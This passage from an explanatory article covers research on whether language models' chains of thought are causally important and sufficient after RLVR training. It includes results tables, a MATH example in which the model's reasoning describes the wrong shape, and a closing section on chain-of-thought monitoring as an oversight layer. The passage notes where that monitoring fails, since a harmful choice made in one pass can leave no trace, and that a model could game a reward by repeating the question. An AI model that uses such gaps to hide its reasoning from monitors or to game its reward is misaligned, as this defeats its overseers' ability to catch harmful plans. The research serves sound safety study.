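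On the most difficult level of the MATH dataset, by contrast, RLVR raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. In the Reasoning Gym tasks, too, causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. These results suggest that models rely on their chains of thought when they cannot solve a problem without them.

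Sullivan and Koller's models also used their chains of thought. When the researchers replaced a chain with one the model had written for a different question, the average probability of the model's original answer fell by roughly 0.3 to 0.9 in the RLVR runs.

Neither of Yu and colleagues' measures detects wrong reasoning. The MATH example in their paper asks for the area between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|. The trained model describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which gives 4.5. The region is actually a square with diagonals of length 3, whose area is also 4.5. A reader could follow the chain to the right answer without noticing that it describes the wrong shape.

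The sufficiency measure can also be too strict. A chain may score 0 because it leaves out numbers from the question, even though anyone checking the reasoning would normally have the question too.

### Improving the chain before or during RL

Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero and fine-tuned the model on a few worked examples before RL. The examples came from OpenAI's o3-mini and contained the reasoning without the final answer. The approximate scores after RL were:

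| Worked examples before RL | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of examples. Without examples, the model rarely wrote out the intermediate steps, so RL had little useful reasoning to reinforce. With 64 examples, the model learned to write the full matrix after each operation, and RL then reinforced this behaviour.

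Adding either score to the reward also raised that score and generally raised the other, while accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. Models could have increased sufficiency simply by repeating the question, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question from the chains. These results, a kind of evidence that the third theorem cannot provide, show no trade-off between clear reasoning and accuracy on these tasks. However, the models were small and people can easily write down solutions to the tasks, so a trade-off could still appear on research problems.

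### Reading the reasoning to oversee models

Some developers read chains of thought, usually with the help of another model, to catch harmful plans before an AI system carries them out. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists this monitoring as one of several layers of defence. It works best on tasks the model cannot do without writing out its steps, because a harmful choice made in a single pass may leave no trace in the text. Developers also need to check regularly that familiar words in the reasoning still mean what they appear to mean, especially after long RL on unfamiliar tasks.
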